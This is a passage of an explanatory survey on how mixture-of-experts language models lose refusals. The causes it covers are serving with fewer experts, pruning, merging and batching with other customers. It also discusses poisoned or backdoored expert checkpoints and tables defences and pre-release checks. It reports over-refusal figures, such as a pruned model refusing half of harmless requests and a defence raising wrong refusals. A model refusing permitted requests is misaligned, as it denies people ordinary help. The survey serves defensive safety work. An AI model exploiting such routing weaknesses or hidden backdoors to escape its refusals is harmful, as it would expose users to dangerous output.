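| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 6.6% | 6.0% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 10.0% | 5.8% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | Yes | 86.9% | 81.6% | −5.3 |

Scores on MMLU fell by at most 1.8 points, so an accuracy check would have missed the problem. However, the three models whose ASR rose significantly were already weak against this jailbreak, and the Qwen1.5 model showed no net change on plain requests. Human labellers who counted only clearly harmful answers found a rise of 13.6 points in the Qwen1.5 model and 2.5 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

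The second column helps explain which models got worse. In the first section's example, a model that doesn't rescale gives experts A and B weights of 0.61 and 0.22. If the operator allows only one expert, A keeps its 0.61 and the layer loses about a quarter of its total routing weight. A model that rescales would give A a weight of 1.0 and lose none.

To separate the two effects, the researchers kept all the experts but reduced their weights by the amount that truncation would have removed. This alone raised the attack success rate in all three affected models. Removing experts while restoring the total weight raised it only in the Qwen1.5 model. So in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the size of the routed experts' combined output seems to matter more than which low-ranked experts are missing. This doesn't fit well with the idea that refusals depend on a few particular experts, although the experiment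 removed only the experts with the least weight.

Most of the rise in harmful replies comes from running fewer experts on the prompt and the first token of the reply. Running fewer experts only for those tokens reproduced 91 per cent of the rise in the Qwen1.5 model and 62 per cent in OLMoE. Of the 101 replies that turned harmful in the Qwen1.5 model, 92 already differed from the original model's reply at the first token.

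The proposed repair runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then switches to fewer. It brought the attack success rates of the three affected models to within 1.3 points of their original levels. On 889 new requests, it worked almost as well in two of the models but removed only 56 per cent of the rise in attack success in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It also works less well against jailbreaks that delay the model's decision beyond the opening of the reply, and the researchers didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it.

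Large services have little reason to risk running fewer experts. Doing so made replies 15 to 28 per cent faster when the server processed 8 requests together, but at most 5 per cent faster at 128 requests in four of the six models timed, because a large batch uses almost every expert anyway. Small installations gain the most speed, and their operators are probably also the least likely to test refusals.

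### What happens to refusals when developers delete experts?

Using fewer experts per token saves time but not memory. To save memory, developers can permanently delete experts (pruning) or average several into one (merging). *REAP the Experts* (2025) describes how, after pruning, the router selects an expert that it previously left out. Masking has the same effect, so pruning resembles the experiments in *SAFEX* on a much larger scale. Deleting a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts removes 1,536, while Lai and colleagues masked 12.

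Pruning usually removes the experts that contribute least on a sample of text, while Lai and colleagues masked heavily used ones. When Wu and colleagues removed little-used experts, refusals barely changed. Pruning could still weaken refusals if the sample doesn't resemble harmful requests. Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026), in *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts*, choose which experts to delete using 250 examples from a general instruction dataset. An expert that mainly helps with refusals in a language missing from the sample would look dispensable.

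Refusal rates from before and after permanent expert pruning are hard to find, and a "safety" score may not measure refusals. Goel and colleagues' score combines tests of gender bias, common misconceptions and moral judgement. Deleting a random quarter of gpt-oss-20b's experts, followed by a short retraining, raised this score from 58.2 to 58.7. Deleting a random half gave 57.8, while the score on science and medical questions fell from 56.8 to 44.8. Because the safety score changes so little even when half the experts are deleted, it can't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

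*Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* looks at safety and fairness more broadly in Qwen3-30B-A3B and a 21-billion-parameter ERNIE model. Merging produced the least stable results. Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, was generally more stable but still changed behaviour. Some heavily pruned models looked more stable on certain fairness tests even though their text had drifted further from the original model's.

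*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports refusal rates after a different kind of pruning, in which whole layers were removed from small language models. Refusals of unsafe requests fell from 66–97 per cent to 29–51 per cent. Brief retraining restored a Qwen model's original behaviour when the data included safety examples. A version retrained without them refused 50 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 97 per cent before pruning. It also refused fewer harmless requests (6 per cent instead of 51), so part of the change was an improvement.

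The retraining step may matter as much as the choice of experts. Goel and colleagues freeze the router and surviving experts and retrain only attention. In the SafeMoE experiments, training attention alone was enough to remove refusals. A developer who wants to keep refusals after pruning should probably include examples of them in both the sample used to choose experts and the retraining data.

The loss of output quality also limits how many experts companies can prune. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), a study of production tasks, advises deleting no more than 25 per cent of experts in products that generate text. At 50 per cent, even the better method lost 25 points on email templates. A company that follows this advice will avoid the most drastic cuts, even if it isn't concerned about safety.

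### Installing someone else's checkpoint

Pruned models also reach people who had no part in pruning them. *RAZOR* (2026), which presents a pruning method, comes with eight public checkpoints. In its ethics statement, *RAZOR* acknowledges that deleting experts can change safety behaviour even when it preserves task scores, and calls for separate safety tests before deployment. It adds that a pruned model isn't necessarily safe just because it agrees with the original model on safety-related inputs. The original may have been unsafe on those inputs.

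Each of these checkpoints includes a list of the experts it kept, so the recipient can do a simple check for tampering by comparing those experts with the originals. If the publisher only deleted experts, the remaining ones should match exactly. The recipient can make this comparison without knowing what a backdoor would look like. It is harder for a merged checkpoint, whose experts are averages, and is of little use if the publisher also fine-tuned the remaining experts.

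Fine-tuned checkpoints remain the hardest case, because a backdoor can be hidden in frequently used experts as well as rarely used ones. Dense models can carry backdoors too, so the risk that the MoE design clearly adds comes from assembling a model from separately supplied experts. A developer who does this should test each supplied model on harmful requests, which would probably have exposed the poisoned expert in *MOEVIL*.

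### Customers who share a server

Of these weaknesses, slower service has the strongest evidence. An attacker can alter another customer's answer only if the serving program limits expert capacity, which current programs don't appear to do by default.

Some newer ways to speed up servers could bring back the same kind of dependence. *SafeStart* describes methods that redirect tokens to experts the batch is already using, or cap the number of experts a batch may use. A customer's tokens then go to different experts depending on the other requests in the batch, even if no expert is full.

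Suppose a request would normally use experts A and B, but the rest of the batch uses A and C. A server might send the request to A and C instead to avoid loading B. If B contributed to a refusal, the model might answer a request that it would have refused if the request had been processed alone. This example is hypothetical, but the effect of using fewer experts shows that small changes made for speed can change whether a model refuses. An operator who adopts such a method should test refusals in mixed batches.

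### What do developers' own tests cover?

OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, as released, stays below the company's thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber security and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also fine-tuned the model for harmful use in the first two areas to find the most a misuser could achieve with the weights (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, 2025).

Such a test covers attacks on experts indirectly. Removing refusals by any method can only expose abilities the model already has, and fine-tuning to maximise those abilities should reveal at least as much. This argument holds only for the kinds of harm tested, and only if the fine-tuning was thorough. It does not apply to backdoors or accidental changes by an operator.

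OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days.

Other developers publish large tests of ordinary behaviour. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tests every model in its family on 88 English safety tasks, with 16,458 scored answers per model. It also tests a model as an agent on 311 tasks, some with malicious instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) uses 224 Korean prompts, 78 per cent of them conversations that build towards a harmful request. Without extended reasoning, the ASR was 12.1 per cent for A.X K2, 21.9 per cent for Qwen3.5 and 66.1 per cent for GLM-5.1.

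The developer of A.X K2 wrote and collected those prompts, so they may favour its own model. But the 54-point gap between the best and worst results is far larger than the effect of running fewer experts in any model in the table above. A company choosing a model would learn more from a comparison like this in its own language than from most studies of routing.

A developer's safety test results apply to the model as the developer ran it. A company that prunes the model, or runs it with fewer experts, has a different system and needs separate results for it. Developers could help by publishing refusal rates for the reduced versions that companies are likely to use.

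### What would the defences cost?

Computing power isn't the main obstacle for small models. Retraining Qwen3-30B-A3B with RASA takes about two hours. Liang and colleagues also tried a more elaborate way to choose the experts, but it took about 40 times as long per example and gave almost the same safety. Training needed only a quarter to a half of their jailbreak examples. None of the four training defences sends a token through more experts, so they shouldn't slow replies.

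The cost of using RASA on a very large model is much less certain. Liang and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test it on models above 47 billion parameters, and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 35 times that size. They also chose the share of experts to retrain by trying several values, so a developer with a new model may have to pay for several runs. RASA also needs a model that already refuses plain harmful requests, because it uses those refusals as its reference.

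Developers may worry more about wrong refusals, which RASA made nearly five times as common at worst in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Customers notice a wrong refusal at once, but they are unlikely to notice protection against a routing attack that never happens. A company selling an efficient model therefore has a reason to prefer defences that change its behaviour less, even if they block fewer attacks.

Keeping all experts only at the start of a reply has a more predictable effect on speed, and the service is still faster than with all the experts throughout. In *SafeStart*, this method preserved at least 85 per cent of the speed gained by dropping experts when the server processed a fixed batch of 8 or 32 requests. When requests arrived at random, as on a real service, it preserved only 60 to 65 per cent of the gain for the Qwen1.5 model.

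Addressing these weaknesses when designing a model could take less work than repairing them later, but there is little guidance on which design choices to make. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that benchmarks often treat reasoning, efficiency and safety separately, and that researchers don't agree on the best number of experts or type of router.

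### Checks before release

Some useful checks need only harmful and harmless test requests. Others need the weights, an earlier version of the model or the real server.

| Check | What it could reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Measure refusals with fewer experts per token | Refusals lost to a faster serving setting | Results differ between jailbreaks, so one kind isn't enough |
| Measure refusals after pruning, merging or quantisation | Refusals lost when saving memory | Must include harmless requests, or a model that refuses everything looks safe |
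| Measure refusals by language and subject | Gaps in safety training that an average hides | Doesn't show whether particular experts cause the gap |
| Restore the routes from before safety training | Refusals that depend on rerouting | A mismatch between old routes and new experts could also weaken refusals |
| Mask busy experts, and random ones that are equally busy | Refusals concentrated in a few experts | Replacement experts and general damage complicate the result |
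| Fine-tune a copy for harmful use | The most that someone with the weights could achieve | Expensive, and depends on the tester's skill |
| Compare every expert and router with a trusted copy | Where a supplier changed the model | Can't tell legitimate changes from malicious ones |
| Run the same request alone and in full batches | Answers that depend on other customers | Small numerical differences occur anyway |
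| Record the load on each device for unusual text | Overload that ordinary traffic doesn't cause | Depends on how the operator places the experts |

An operator could start with the refusal test at the intended number of experts. In *SafeStart*, running the 472 harmful requests, each in plain form and two jailbreak forms (1,416 in total), took minutes on one graphics processor. Repeated runs of an unchanged model differed by up to 2.75 points, so an operator should repeat the baseline before treating a difference of two or three points as a loss of safety.

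The route-restoration test would be more useful to developers than to customers because it requires the model from before safety training. Liang and colleagues used it to explain how fine-tuning had worked, but a developer could run it on each candidate model before choosing which to release. If a candidate refused far less often with the old routes restored, the developer would have reason to train the experts further before publishing the weights.
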